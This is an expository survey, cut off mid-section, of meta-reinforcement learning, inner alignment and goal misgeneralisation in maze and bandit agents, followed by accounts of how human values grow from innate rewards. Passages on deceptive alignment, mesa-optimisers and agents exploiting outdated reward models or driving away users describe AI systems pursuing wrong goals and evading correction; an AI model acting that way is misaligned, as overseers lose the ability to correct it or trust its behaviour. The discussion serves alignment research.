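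In the outer loop, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over a lifetime. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the memory changes. The review *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the weight updates slow learning and the changes in memory fast adaptation.

Both groups tested their agents on bandits, problems in which each of several levers, or arms, pays out with its own unknown probability. With five arms and 100 pulls, Duan and colleagues' agents earned 78.7 on average, compared with 49.9 for random pulling and 78.3 for the Gittins index, a strategy mathematicians derived for such problems. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network earned 438.9 and the Gittins index earned 463.7. The same network matched the Gittins index when trained to imitate it, so the shortfall came from the outer loop's training and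 not from what the network could represent.

In one of the bandit tasks from Wang and colleagues, the agent had to give up immediate reward to gain information. It had five pulls on eleven arms. Nine arms gave a reward of 1, one gave 5, and the last gave a tenth of the number of the arm that gave 5, so a reward of 0.3 meant that arm 3 was the best. On the first pull, the informative arm gave 0.55 on average, while picking one of the others at random would have given 1.4. The trained agent pulled the informative arm first, then used the result to pull the best arm four times.

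The agents had also learned assumptions from their training tasks. When tested on pairs of arms with unrelated payout probabilities, agents trained on pairs whose probabilities always summed to 1 did worse than agents trained on pairs with unrelated probabilities. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the network's inputs, performance fell to chance, because the agent had no other information about which arm was better.

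### Dopamine as the outer loop

In the 1940s, the psychologist Harry Harlow showed monkeys two unfamiliar objects, one of which brought food. Each pair appeared six times, with their left and right positions shuffled, then a new pair replaced it. With practice, the monkeys learned to guess once and then keep choosing the object that brought food. The recurrent agents learned to do the same with pictures they had never seen.

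Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, proposed that the brain also uses meta-reinforcement learning. Neuroscientists commonly compare dopamine to the temporal-difference error, a signal that strengthens or weakens connections between neurons. In their model, dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex slowly over many tasks, until the cortex can learn a new task through its activity alone. They recreated six neuroscience experiments with a recurrent network representing the cortex, and the network adapted to new tasks with its weights frozen.

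A simulation can show that such a system would behave like an animal without showing that the animal's brain works that way. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes more direct evidence from a 2023 study by Hattori and colleagues, who used a task in which the better choice kept reversing. They found that improvement from one session to the next depended on changes to connections in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex, while learning within a session depended on that region's ongoing activity.

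### Emergent algorithm or ordinary policy

Wang and colleagues described their trained networks as implementing "a second, quite separate RL procedure". Some people concerned with AI safety took this unrequested learning algorithm as a warning that networks may also develop goals nobody asked for, and that this may be hard to prevent.

In an online discussion, a critic objected that the result was basic reinforcement-learning theory. An agent that cannot observe its task has to base its actions on its history, so any policy that does well will try the arms and then settle on the best one. The network receives the reward as one more observation, and an outer loop that scores whole lifetimes selects for this behaviour.

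The critic accepted that one could also call the result a learning algorithm, so the two sides agreed about the behaviour but differed over what it implies about the inside of the network. Harlow's task requires little more than remembering the picture that was rewarded or avoiding the one that was not. Another of Wang and colleagues' experiments requires more. The agent gave recent results more weight when rewards changed quickly than when they changed slowly, as a good statistician would. But a fixed formula for updating estimates could do that as well, without comparing any plans.

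The distinction matters because *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), calls a system an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything. Behaviour alone cannot show whether a network is an optimiser in this sense. The paper cites *RL²* as a demonstration that recurrent networks can learn optimisation algorithms. However, a network's high scores on bandits while its weights are frozen are weak evidence that it searches internally, even though they are good evidence that it can learn to adapt.

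### Reward in training only

In these experiments the agent received the reward at every step, so it only had to remember which actions had led to reward. Jan Leike, an AI alignment researcher, describes a variant in *What is inner alignment?* in which the network never receives the reward, in training or afterwards. The training algorithm still adds up the reward at the end of each lifetime and uses the total to update the weights.

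This would not work in an ordinary bandit, as the fall to chance performance showed. In Leike's bandit, each arm returns an observation $o$, a list of numbers, and the hidden reward is $r = f(o)$, where $f$ is the same in every task. The agent can do well on a new bandit only if it has learned roughly what $f$ is and looks for arms whose observations give a high $f(o)$. Its approximation of $f$ is an implicit reward that guides its behaviour even though it never receives the primary reward.

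Leike argues that this situation is common. Suppose a developer trains a language model to play unfamiliar board games from written rules. During training, a program can score each game. Later, people invent their own games and nobody supplies a score, so the model has to work out from the rules what counts as winning. It may misunderstand the rules and plan well towards the wrong goal.

Leike defines inner misalignment as a mismatch, at test time, between this implicit reward and the desired reward. Hubinger and colleagues had introduced a similar idea in different terms. Their base objective is what training selects for, which in this setting is the primary reward. Their mesa-objective is what a learned optimiser uses in its own search. ("Mesa", meaning below in Greek, is the counterpart of "meta", meaning above.) Inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base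 objective, and outer alignment is the problem of making the base objective match what the designers want.

The definitions overlap but differ in two ways. Hubinger and colleagues count an implicit reward as a mesa-objective only if the network performs a search, whereas Leike requires only that the network represent a reward and act on it. Leike also compares the implicit reward with the desired reward rather than the training reward. If an agent perfectly learned a mistaken training reward, Hubinger and colleagues would call the failure outer misalignment, but Leike's definition, read literally, would also count it as inner misalignment. This second difference disappears when the training reward is the desired one, as in his bandit example.

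### Two weights that sum to 1

A small version of that bandit shows how the mismatch arises. Each arm displays a picture. Triangles are worth 1 and circles are worth 0, whatever their colour. In training, every triangle is yellow and every circle is red. Let $s$ be 1 for a triangle and 0 for a circle, let $c$ be 1 for yellow and 0 for red, and suppose the agent's implicit reward is

$$\hat r = w_c\,c + w_s\,s.$$

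Since $c = s$ for every picture in training, $\hat r = (w_c + w_s)\,s$, and any two weights that sum to 1 predict the reward perfectly. The training data cannot tell the rows of this table apart:

| Weight on colour | Weight on shape | Yellow triangle | Red circle | Yellow circle | Red triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
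| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *True reward* | | *1* | *0* | *0* | *1* |

At test time, one arm shows a yellow circle and another a red triangle. An agent that puts a weight of 0.7 on colour scores the circle at 0.7 and the triangle at 0.3, so it chooses the circle and earns nothing. It makes the same mistake every time colour and shape favour different arms. An agent that puts a weight of 0.3 on colour also has the wrong reward function, since it assigns some reward to a yellow circle, but it correctly chooses the triangle here.

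The agent's initial weights can determine its final ones. Whenever a yellow triangle appears, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, because both features are present. If both weights start at zero, both end at 0.5. If the random initial weights are 0.4 on colour and 0 on shape, training splits the remaining 0.6 equally between them, and they end at 0.7 and 0.3. The error is then zero, so further training on the same kind of picture changes nothing. A network that learns colour faster than shape could reach the same result from zero.

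### The yellow gem

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. In the early version that Leike describes, an agent learned to reach a yellow gem in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It consistently went to the star. In the published version, the training target was a yellow diagonal line, and the choice was between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem 89 percent of the time, excluding mazes where the red line blocked the way.

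Leike concedes that nobody could expect the agent to know which feature its designers had in mind. He is concerned that the agent stayed good at solving mazes while it headed for the wrong object. This is goal misgeneralisation, which Langosco and colleagues contrast with the more familiar failure in which an agent does nothing sensible in a new situation. Their agents had no memory, so they could not have inferred a goal during a lifetime, as Leike's bandit agent must. Langosco and colleagues also say that their paper does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation. Its experiments show the mismatch in behaviour, but not how the network represents the goal.

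Another of the experiments used CoinRun, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. Its value function and policy made different mistakes. The value estimates were highest just in front of the end wall, where the coin used to be. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the policy carried on through it in all 114 cases, so inspecting only the value function would have given a wrong prediction of the agent's behavior.

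Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated the preference for yellow by training over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. A screen image stores separate numbers for red, green and blue, and yellow is red plus green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using only the green numbers, and such an agent would respond to a green line in the same way. When 100 agents that differed only in their random seed had to choose between a green line and a yellow gem, many went to the line and others to the gem. Those that chose the line seem to prefer shape to colour, but the evidence suggests that most had arbitrarily come to rely on one colour channel.

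As in the bandit, the random seed sets the initial weights, but here it also sets the mazes the agent sees in training. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, exactly one was competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A single training run may therefore be weak evidence of what another run of the same procedure will produce.

### Goals from earlier training

By 2026, research had moved on to predicting which goal an agent will end up with. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects with particular colours and shapes. Most of the agents were trained in two stages, with a different target in each. Brown and Young then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects and used some of the pairs to fit one score per object. The scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach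 more often in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs. Training had not required this consistency, since the agents had only ever had to reach one object.

Shape generally mattered more than colour, the opposite of the original maze result. Brown and Young attribute this to the kind of image-processing network they used, so it isn't a general rule. Values from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second target lacked, which is more important for understanding how goals are stored.

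Their model of this process extends the two-weight bandit. The agent has a value for each feature, and training on a target changes the values of that target's features until they sum to a fixed number. Take that number to be 1 and let all features learn equally fast. Training on a yellow line gives 0.5 to yellow and 0.5 to line. If the target then becomes a red line, its value starts at 0.5, because of its shape, and the missing 0.5 divides equally:

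| | Yellow | Red | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on yellow lines | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After further training on red lines | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| After training on red lines only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The repeated feature grows stronger, and red gains only half of what it would have gained without the first stage. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red gem, the agent would choose yellow, even though its latest training was entirely about red. Brown and Young found all three effects, persistence, strengthening and inhibition, in their agents. Geometrically, each stage moves the list of values in a straight line to the nearest point where the new target has the required total.

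The full model also allows some features to be learned faster than others, and training on one feature to change the value of another. With 57 parameters shared by an enlarged set of 298 agents, it predicted preferences better than the alternatives Brown and Young tried. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training could predict the preferences of those with two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains little of the overall variation. All the agents used the same algorithm and type of network. Brown and Young trained only one agent per sequence, so given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found about seeds, the result for any single sequence could be an accident.

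### Finding the disagreements before deployment

The obvious fix is to include some red triangles and yellow circles in training. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the rightmost fifth of the level, and their agent then collected coins placed anywhere in the level.

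The required share can be larger. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the corner of a maze. With ordinary training on random mazes, the mouse learned to go to the corner rather than to the cheese unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 percent of the mazes. In another maze environment, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, placing it off the dish in about 1 percent of mazes was enough.

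The bandit shows why rare disagreements have so little effect. If one task in 10,000 pairs a yellow circle with a red triangle, the agent with 0.7 on colour loses a reward of 1 in that task and nothing in the rest. Its average reward is only 0.0001 below perfect, and real training always stops short of perfect. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can still meet the training standard when the share of revealing tasks is no larger than the shortfall allowed in training.

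One proposal is to train on the tasks with the highest regret, which is the gap between the agent's performance and that of the best possible policy. For the bandit agent, regret is 0 when colour and shape agree and 1 when they conflict, so an adversary that picks tasks to maximise regret would present only tasks where they conflict. In theory, an agent that keeps its worst-case regret small cannot misgeneralise badly on any mixture of the available tasks.

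In practice, the adversary has to find and recognise those tasks. The strongest version could modify levels and knew the best achievable score in each. It kept agents pursuing the right goal in all three test environments, even when only one training level in 100,000 was revealing. Without any revealing levels, it could help only if its modifications could create them. When it had to estimate the best achievable score from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complicated environment.

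### Retraining with a reward that people trust

Some conflicts will still appear only after deployment. Leike proposes retraining the agent on the new tasks with a reward function that is reliable there. This works quickly in the bandit. The agent with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 predicts a reward of 0.7 for a yellow circle and gets 0, and predicts 0.3 for a red triangle and gets 1. If each update corrects half the error, the weights become 0.35 and 0.65 after one example of each, and the agent chooses the triangle.

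Leike sets three conditions for retraining to work: people must be able to evaluate the agent's behavior reliably, they must detect when the tasks change, and in high-stakes settings the agent must explore safely until retraining has taken effect. He presents this as good news, because designers have to solve these problems for outer alignment anyway. But retraining still leaves those problems to be solved.

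Correcting the agent's goal depends mostly on reliable evaluation. If the designers' own reward model learned from yellow triangles and red circles, it may have the same 0.7 on colour, and retraining against it would reinforce the agent's mistake. Abdel Sadek and colleagues similarly assume that the reward stays correct in exactly the unusual cases where goals diverge, though they acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong there. Evaluation must also be able to expose the error. Hubinger and colleagues describe an extreme case, deceptive alignment, in which a capable system with the wrong objective learns to behave as if it had the right one, so rewarding good behaviour would not correct the objective.

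One group reports doing without the trusted reward. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent called ACE first learned with the coin at the right-hand end, then continued to learn, without reward information, in levels with the coin elsewhere. The paper reports that it went for the coin. An agent can learn from unlabelled levels that the coin is not always at the right-hand end, but not which of the two the designers wanted it to reach. Such a method must get that preference from somewhere else, and success in one game does not show that the preference would be right in another.

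Detecting a change is difficult. The agent had seen yellow, red, triangles and circles thousands of times, so a detector that looked for unfamiliar colours or shapes would not flag a yellow circle. Only the combination is new, and most new combinations are harmless. Safe exploration matters because retraining begins after the agent has encountered the new tasks. A wrong pull in a bandit lowers the reward by 1, but some mistakes outside a simulation are irreversible.

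In Brown and Young's results, retraining changed how the agents responded to the new target but often left the old values in place, a complication Leike does not discuss. In the example above, the agent trained on yellow lines and then on red ones reaches red lines as intended but still has a value of 0.5 for yellow. That preference could reappear in a third situation. To remove it, the new training would need to include yellow objects that earn no reward.

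### Changes that the agent causes

The agent itself may change the tasks. Leike points out that any reinforcement-learning agent has an incentive to change which states it encounters, since that is how it obtains more reward. For example, a recommender system can raise engagement by finding better recommendations or by driving away users who are hard to engage. Researchers call changes that the agent causes in this way auto-induced distributional shift.

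This can cause inner misalignment. In Leike's example, the board-game model uses such toxic language that many of its users leave. The remaining users like different games, whose winning conditions the model gets wrong. In the bandit, suppose a supplier makes more of whatever the agent picks. Because the agent prefers yellow circles, its future tasks fill up with them, and the conflicts that were once too rare to correct become common.

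They also become easier to notice, which should help if the retraining keeps up. Leike warns that the agent may change its tasks faster than people can update a reward model built from human feedback, and says that agents in past work exploited reward models that were out of date. He argues for the board-game case but gives no experimental evidence. The maze studies cannot provide that evidence, because an agent's actions in Brown and Young's mazes don't affect which maze it gets next.

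## How human values may grow out of innate rewards, 2019 to 2025

A program signalled to the maze agents whether they had reached the right object, but animals get no such signal from the world. An apple has a taste and a colour but no reward value attached, so the animal's own brain has to work out how good it is. *Where does value come from?* (Juechems and Summerfield, 2019) called this problem the reward paradox.

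### Distance to a desired state

Juechems and Summerfield accept the usual view that evolution built the reward function for needs such as hunger and fatigue, which have their own circuits in the brain, but they doubt that this explains everything people value. A hamburger is worth less to someone who is nervous before an exam, and even less to a committed vegetarian. Hunger can be treated as part of the agent's environment, as it was in the grid world with food and water, but a mood or a moral conviction is harder to treat that way. Points in a video game also disappear once the agent receives them, whereas food stays in the body and money stays in the bank, and both change the value of getting more.

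Juechems and Summerfield instead build on Hull's drive theory and later homeostatic models, in which the brain has a desired level, or setpoint, for each of several quantities. Reward is the reduction in the overall distance to the setpoints. With $\theta_{i,t}$ for the present level of quantity $i$ and $\theta_i^*$ for its setpoint, one version is

$$\delta_t = \sqrt{\sum_i (\theta_i^* - \theta_{i,t})^2}, \qquad R_{t+1} = \delta_t - \delta_{t+1}.$$

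Take an animal that is four meals short of its setpoint for food and three drinks short of its setpoint for water, so that its distance is 5. If it only eats, it gets these rewards:

| Meal | Meals still needed | Distance afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 4.24 | 0.76 |
| Second | 2 | 3.61 | 0.64 |
| Third | 1 | 3.16 | 0.44 |
| Fourth | 0 | 3.00 | 0.16 |
| Fifth | One too many | 3.16 | −0.16 |

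Each meal earns less reward than the one before because thirst makes up a growing share of the remaining distance. At the start, a drink would earn 0.53, less than a meal would. After two meals, a drink would earn 0.78, so the animal should now drink. Like Ackley and Littman's signal, this reward is a change in a score, so without discounting, an animal gains nothing overall by making itself hungry in order to eat.

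Juechems and Summerfield propose that people also acquire setpoints for money, status, health and moral worth. A student chooses the goal of becoming a lawyer without comparing the total reward of every possible career, then does what brings her closer to it, such as studying for her exams. Similarly, some taxi drivers go home once they have earned a fixed amount, even on busy days.

In a 2019 study by Juechems and colleagues, people collected lions and elephants for a virtual zoo and earned money based on the number of the scarcer animal, so someone with two lions and six elephants earned two units. People's choices depended on how many animals were on offer and how unbalanced the zoo was, and activity in parts of the medial prefrontal cortex tracked the imbalance and its correction. The experiment shows that people can value things by their distance from a goal, but because the payment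 rule made balance the best strategy, it doesn't show that people want balance when they aren't paid for it.

Distance to a setpoint cannot explain all behaviour. Animals keep eating after experimenters put food directly into their stomachs, and hungry animals will drink saccharin water, which has no nutritional value. Juechems and Summerfield accept that liking alone drives some behaviour.

Juechems and Summerfield also leave open where the setpoints come from. The ones for food and water are presumably innate, but people aren't born wanting to be lawyers. In standard reinforcement learning, an agent pursues a goal because of the reward it brings. If reward is itself progress towards a goal, that explanation is circular. They suggest that some goals begin as means to simpler ones and that others come from friends or advertising, but they admit that they do not know how people arrive at their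 goals.

### Values learned as concepts

In 2023, AI alignment researchers debated a speculative account that traces these goals to language and culture. It assumes that the brain learns most of its picture of the world by prediction, without needing reward. People constantly talk about what is fair, generous or shameful, so a child who learns to predict what people say and do will form those concepts.

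Learned concepts carry no value at first. Innate rewards, such as food and the absence of pain, train a separate system that takes these concepts as input and estimates how rewarding each situation will be. For example, a child who is praised for sharing learns to value generosity highly. The estimate can then serve as a reward for new behaviour, which makes it a secondary reward function in the sense used here.

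According to this account, innate rewards control behaviour most strongly when food or safety is at stake. People in rich countries seldom face that situation, so their innate rewards give little guidance for most of the day. They rely instead on their idea of what a person like them should do, which comes mainly from the people around them.

The account also explains how values could change without any new experience of reward. Suppose the brain represents each concept by two numbers and values it by the first number alone. Loyalty is (1, 0), with a value of 1, and a certain political party is (0, 1), with a value of 0. If speeches keep mentioning the two together, the brain's prediction system will represent them as more alike, and the party might move to (0.6, 0.8). Its value is now 0.6, although the rule for assigning value has not changed and the listener has received no reward from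 the party. This might be why propaganda can work by repetition alone, and why people who share one political opinion often share others with no logical connection to it.

Habits of thought could outlast the values that produced them, because changing an estimate of value does not immediately change habits a person has practised. Under this account, human values would therefore be inconsistent. The account includes no experiments, and its author expected many of the details to be wrong.

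### Is the wish for approval innate?

One critic replied that the account underrates innate rewards. A person who is warm and well fed still wants to impress friends, and the critic saw no reason to class this desire differently from hunger. If social drives are innate, innate rewards do not become scarce when people have enough to eat.

The critic also denied that words have a special role. Many words have two meanings, and people easily value one without valuing the other. Some people find it hard to put their values into words, and some seem to have little inner speech.

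Both objections led to partial agreement. The account's author accepted that social status is directly rewarding but argued that culture determines how people pursue it, so the same drive can produce very different behaviour in different societies. He also said that he had used "linguistic" concepts to mean abstract concepts in general, which language shapes and communicates. This clarification largely resolves the dispute about words.

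The critic did not think social drives explain behaviour directly. He said, for example, that social drives and his experiences had taught him to value integrity, but that he now felt some motivation to act with integrity even when he was sure nobody would find out. Both sides would therefore expect a person to keep some values when nobody is watching, so evidence that people do this cannot show which side is right.

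A better test would vary how people acquire the value. Two groups could learn the same unfamiliar ideal from the same stories, one from people whose approval they want and the other with no approval to gain. If culture can give a concept value by associating it with other valued concepts, both groups should come to pursue the ideal. If the value depends on social reward, only the first group should. The experiment would be difficult because people who read a story alone may still imagine what others would think of them.

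The evidence supports the critic's first objection better than the power of culture alone. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, points out that very young children in every culture studied spontaneously help adults and seek closeness and joint attention. Researchers have yet to show that verbal instruction can make people want something for its own sake, since people who follow an instruction may simply want approval.

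### A means that becomes an end

Rigoli mainly asks how something neutral becomes an end, meaning something a person or animal wants for its own sake. An animal that presses a lever for a light may want the light itself or expect it to lead to food. In the second case, the animal has learned a fact about the world, and its reward function is unchanged.

Parkinson and colleagues distinguished between the two possibilities in 2005. They taught rats that a cue came before sugar water, then gave them sugar water with lithium chloride, which made them ill, so the sugar lost its appeal. The rats could then press a lever that produced the cue but no sugar. If they had wanted the cue only because it led to sugar, they should have stopped pressing. They kept pressing, which Rigoli takes as proof that conditioned reinforcement can add new ends to a reward function.

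A value may become more independent as it gets further from its source. In a 1980 experiment by Rescorla, animals learned that a light came before food, and then that a tone came before the light. After the food lost its value, they stopped reacting to the light but still reacted to the tone. But Rescorla measured reactions such as approach or salivation, and nobody has yet tested whether animals would work for the tone after the food lost its value.

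Rigoli proposes that the brain stores the value a cue has acquired and uses it as a reward when planning. In the chip machine example, treating acquired value as a reward led the agent to shuffle chips forever. Extinction gives animals some protection against this, although it is unclear whether it erases the value or only suppresses it in one setting. Studies suggest that people form their ethical values mostly in childhood and adolescence and largely keep them afterwards.

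Human ideals are much more complex than lights and tones. Rigoli suggests that a person might first learn to value attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and obeying parents. The person might then infer that all three are ways of respecting tradition and begin to pursue tradition itself. No experiment has tested this proposal.

The other process Rigoli describes, imitative incentive learning, needs no pairing with an innate reward. A person sees what somebody else is pursuing and adopts it as an end. Copying is common, but most studies of it allow simpler explanations. In one study, reading about a person who was trying to earn money made participants work harder for money, but only if they already cared about money.

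The best evidence comes from a 2008 study by Greer and Singer-Dudek of children aged three to five. At first, giving the children a plastic disc for each correct answer did not improve their performance. The children then watched others receive discs, but could not see what those children were doing. After that, receiving discs did improve their performance. Because the children had never exchanged the discs for anything, Rigoli concludes that the discs had become ends in themselves. However, the children might have thought the discs were useful for something, or wanted them in order to be like the others.

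Rigoli also speculates about why each process evolved. Working out every consequence of an action is impossible in chess, and probably was in hunting too. An animal that wants whatever has usually led to food doesn't need to plan as far ahead. Singh and colleagues found the same benefit in rewards for opening boxes. Adopting other people's aims would help because people who want the same things have more to gain from working together.

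### Rewarding oneself for reaching a goal

People can also value an outcome because it meets a goal they have had for only a few minutes. In *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2023) used this idea to explain an odd result from choice experiments.

In one of these, 800 people learned to choose between abstract symbols that appeared in fixed pairs. Each choice earned either 10 points or nothing in some pairs, and either 1 point or nothing in others. The better symbol in a pair earned points 75 percent of the time and the worse one 25 percent. In a later test, people chose between the worse symbol from a 10-point pair, worth 2.5 points on average, and the better symbol from a 1-point pair, worth 0.75. They picked the symbol with the higher average only 42 percent of the time.

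According to one explanation, range adaptation, people rescale each outcome so that the worst one in its context counts as 0 and the best one as 1. The two symbols are then worth 0.25 and 0.75, and the less profitable one looks better. Molinaro and Collins proposed instead that people give themselves a reward for making the best available choice and mix it with the points:

$$\tilde r = \omega\, g + (1-\omega)\, r.$$

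Here $r$ is the points earned, $g$ is 1 if the person reached the goal and 0 otherwise, and $\omega$ is the weight on the goal. Suppose that the goal is to get the best outcome in the pair, and that 10 points count as 1. The 10-point symbol then averages 0.25 for any $\omega$. The 1-point symbol reaches the goal 75 percent of the time but brings only 0.075 in points. At $\omega = 0.56$, the average weight that Molinaro and Collins estimated in this experiment, it is worth

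$$0.56 \times 0.75 + 0.44 \times 0.075 \approx 0.45.$$

Anyone with a weight above about 0.26 would prefer the less profitable symbol.

The two explanations make the same prediction here, so Molinaro and Collins designed an experiment in which the predictions differ. People learned about two sets of three symbols. In each set, the symbols earned about 14, 50 and 86 points, and all three appeared together 20 times. The middle symbol also appeared 20 times with only the 14-point symbol in the first set, and 20 times with only the 86-point symbol in the second. It was therefore the best choice in half of its appearances in the first set and in none in the second. Range adaptation gives both middle symbols the same value, $(50-14)/(86-14) = 0.5$.

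When people later had to choose between the two middle symbols, they picked the first 76 percent of the time. They estimated its value at about 56 points and the second's at 39, although both had earned about 50. A second group showed the same preference. A third group could still see the missing symbol and its points on screen, which made it less likely that people were treating each pair as a separate context with its own range.

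The evidence comes from seven studies. Molinaro and Collins fitted their model to data from three published experiments with 935 people in total, and the new experiments are three more. For the seventh study, they had no data and only compared simulations with the published description of the results. The table gives the estimated percentage of people whom each model described best. The hybrid actor–critic learns partly by adjusting how likely it is to choose each option, instead of estimating what the option is worth.

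| Experiment | People | Goal reward | Range adaptation | Hybrid actor–critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2021 | 800 | 34 | 19 | 20 |
| Published in 2018 | 60 | 45 | 52 | 3 |
| Published in 2012 | 75 | 50 | 39 | 0 |
| First new experiment | 50 | 83 | 9 | Not tested |

Range adaptation was slightly ahead in the 2018 data. The goal model did best in the 2021 data, but one of the other models fitted about two-thirds of the people better. Molinaro and Collins also did not test a rival model in which people value an outcome by its rank among those they have seen. Their results support a role for goals in what people learn from a task, but the task made the goal obvious, and the results do not explain why someone would spend years trying to become a lawyer.

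### A separate value for each need

In the setpoint account, what an animal wants changes with its needs, but an ordinary value function takes time to adjust. Wolfe's thirsty chimpanzees chose the red chips, which could be exchanged for water. An animal that had learned a single value for each chip while hungry would have kept choosing white ones until new experience corrected it.

The reward-bases model avoids this by learning a separate value for each kind of reward and adding them up according to present need:

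$$V(s) = \sum_i m_i\, V_i(s).$$

$V_i$ predicts future reward of kind $i$, such as food or water, and $m_i$ is the current weight of that need. Each $V_i$ learns from its own temporal-difference error. If a white chip leads to food one step later and a red chip leads to water, then with a discount of 0.9 the white chip has a food value of 0.9 and a water value of 0, and the red chip has the reverse. With weights of 1 for food and 0.2 for water, the white chip is worth 0.9 and the red chip 0.18. When the animal becomes thirsty and the weights swap, the chips' values swap too, without further experience.

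While the weights stay fixed, nothing is lost by keeping the values separate. The weighted sum of the separate errors is

$$\sum_i m_i\,[\,r_i + \gamma V_i(s') - V_i(s)\,] = \sum_i m_i r_i + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

which is the ordinary error for an agent whose reward is the weighted total.

The setpoint account could supply the weights. For a small change, each need's weight is its deficit divided by the total distance from the setpoint. The animal that was four meals and three drinks short was at a distance of 5, so its weights would be $4/5 = 0.8$ for food and $3/5 = 0.6$ for water. These are close to the rewards of 0.76 for a whole meal and 0.53 for a whole drink.

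The separate values still depend on the policy the animal followed when it learned them. If it always walked to the food machine, its water values reflect only the water it found on that route, and it can't learn about a spring in the other direction by changing the weights.

Experiments with rats suggest that reweighting is not always immediate. Rigoli describes a 1992 study in which Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food and then fed some of them until they were full. The full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones when the lever no longer produced food, but stopped after a few trials when it did, apparently because they had learned what the food was worth to them when full. However, Juechems and Summerfield cite evidence suggesting that hunger immediately changes how fast animals approach food, whatever their previous training. An animal may therefore have to learn which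 needs an outcome serves before a change in those needs can affect how much it will work for that outcome.

### Choosing without a stored price

All these accounts assume that the brain assigns values to things. Hayden and Niv argued in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021) that it may not normally do so. They define economic value as a single number for each item, on one scale that covers apples, money and free time. They don't deny that people can work out such numbers when they need them, but they doubt that people usually choose by comparing them.

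Many neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, fire more for things that an animal prefers. But in an early study of these neurons, the response to a given reward was lower when the alternative was better than when it was worse. If the neurons encoded value on a common scale, their response to a reward should not depend on the alternative. Other neurons in the region fire less for preferred options, and most show no relation to value. Preferred options also attract more attention and prompt more vigorous movement, so a neuron that tracks attention or movement will look like one that tracks value.

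A brain could choose well without assigning each option a value on a common scale. Someone looking for a flat can compare rents first and consider the neighbourhood only if the rents are similar. An animal can also learn a policy directly, as actor–critic agents do. The critic predicts reward, and the actor strengthens actions that turn out better than predicted. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor's final tendencies might be 0, 0, 1 and 0, which is an optimal policy, but these numbers don't show that the fourth action was as good as the third or that the second was better than the first.

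Hayden and Niv see signs of this in the same kind of choices that Molinaro and Collins studied. People often prefer the better of two losing symbols to the worse of two winning ones, perhaps because they learned to choose the first and avoid the second. The hybrid actor–critic fitted two of the three published sets of such data poorly. Molinaro and Collins left it out of the comparison for their new experiment, although direct policy learning could also explain the main result there. The first middle symbol was often the right choice and the second never was, so people would have developed a tendency to choose the first. That tendency alone has a harder time explaining their estimates of the points, unless they inferred those estimates from their own preferences when asked.

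Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test for a common scale. If neurons encode value, their response to two offers of 0.1 millilitres of juice, in a combination new to the animal, should match their response to a single offer of 0.2 millilitres. The response should also stay the same when experimenters change what the animal prefers without changing what it receives. Hayden and Niv knew of no study that had tested the first prediction. In existing studies, changing people's preferences did change activity in the orbitofrontal cortex.

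If they are right, a neuroscientist who wants to study how the brain computes value must first show that it does so in the task at hand. A reward function inferred from someone's choices might also describe those choices accurately without matching anything stored in the brain, and it could then fail to predict how the person would choose among new options.

Their argument concerns the worth of a single item, so it leaves room for another kind of learned value, the critic's forecast of future reward. In Parkinson's experiment, such a forecast could have made the cue reinforcing. The cue's appearance would have been better than the rat expected, which would have strengthened the lever press that produced it. The rat could have learned to work for the cue this way without ever comparing it with food on a common scale.

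## Why a learned value can depart from its source, 2022 to 2025

In an experiment by Parkinson, rats kept pressing a lever for a cue that predicted sugar, even after the sugar had lost its appeal. The value they had learned for the cue no longer matched its source. An artificial agent's learned values can also depart from their source, in at least three ways. Its learned reward function may reward the means to a goal as if it were the goal, that function may become outdated, or the agent may avoid the experiences that would change what it values.

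### Waiting beside the goal

Suppose an agent is one step from a goal that gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.9. The state beside the goal has a value of 1 because the reward arrives on the next step.

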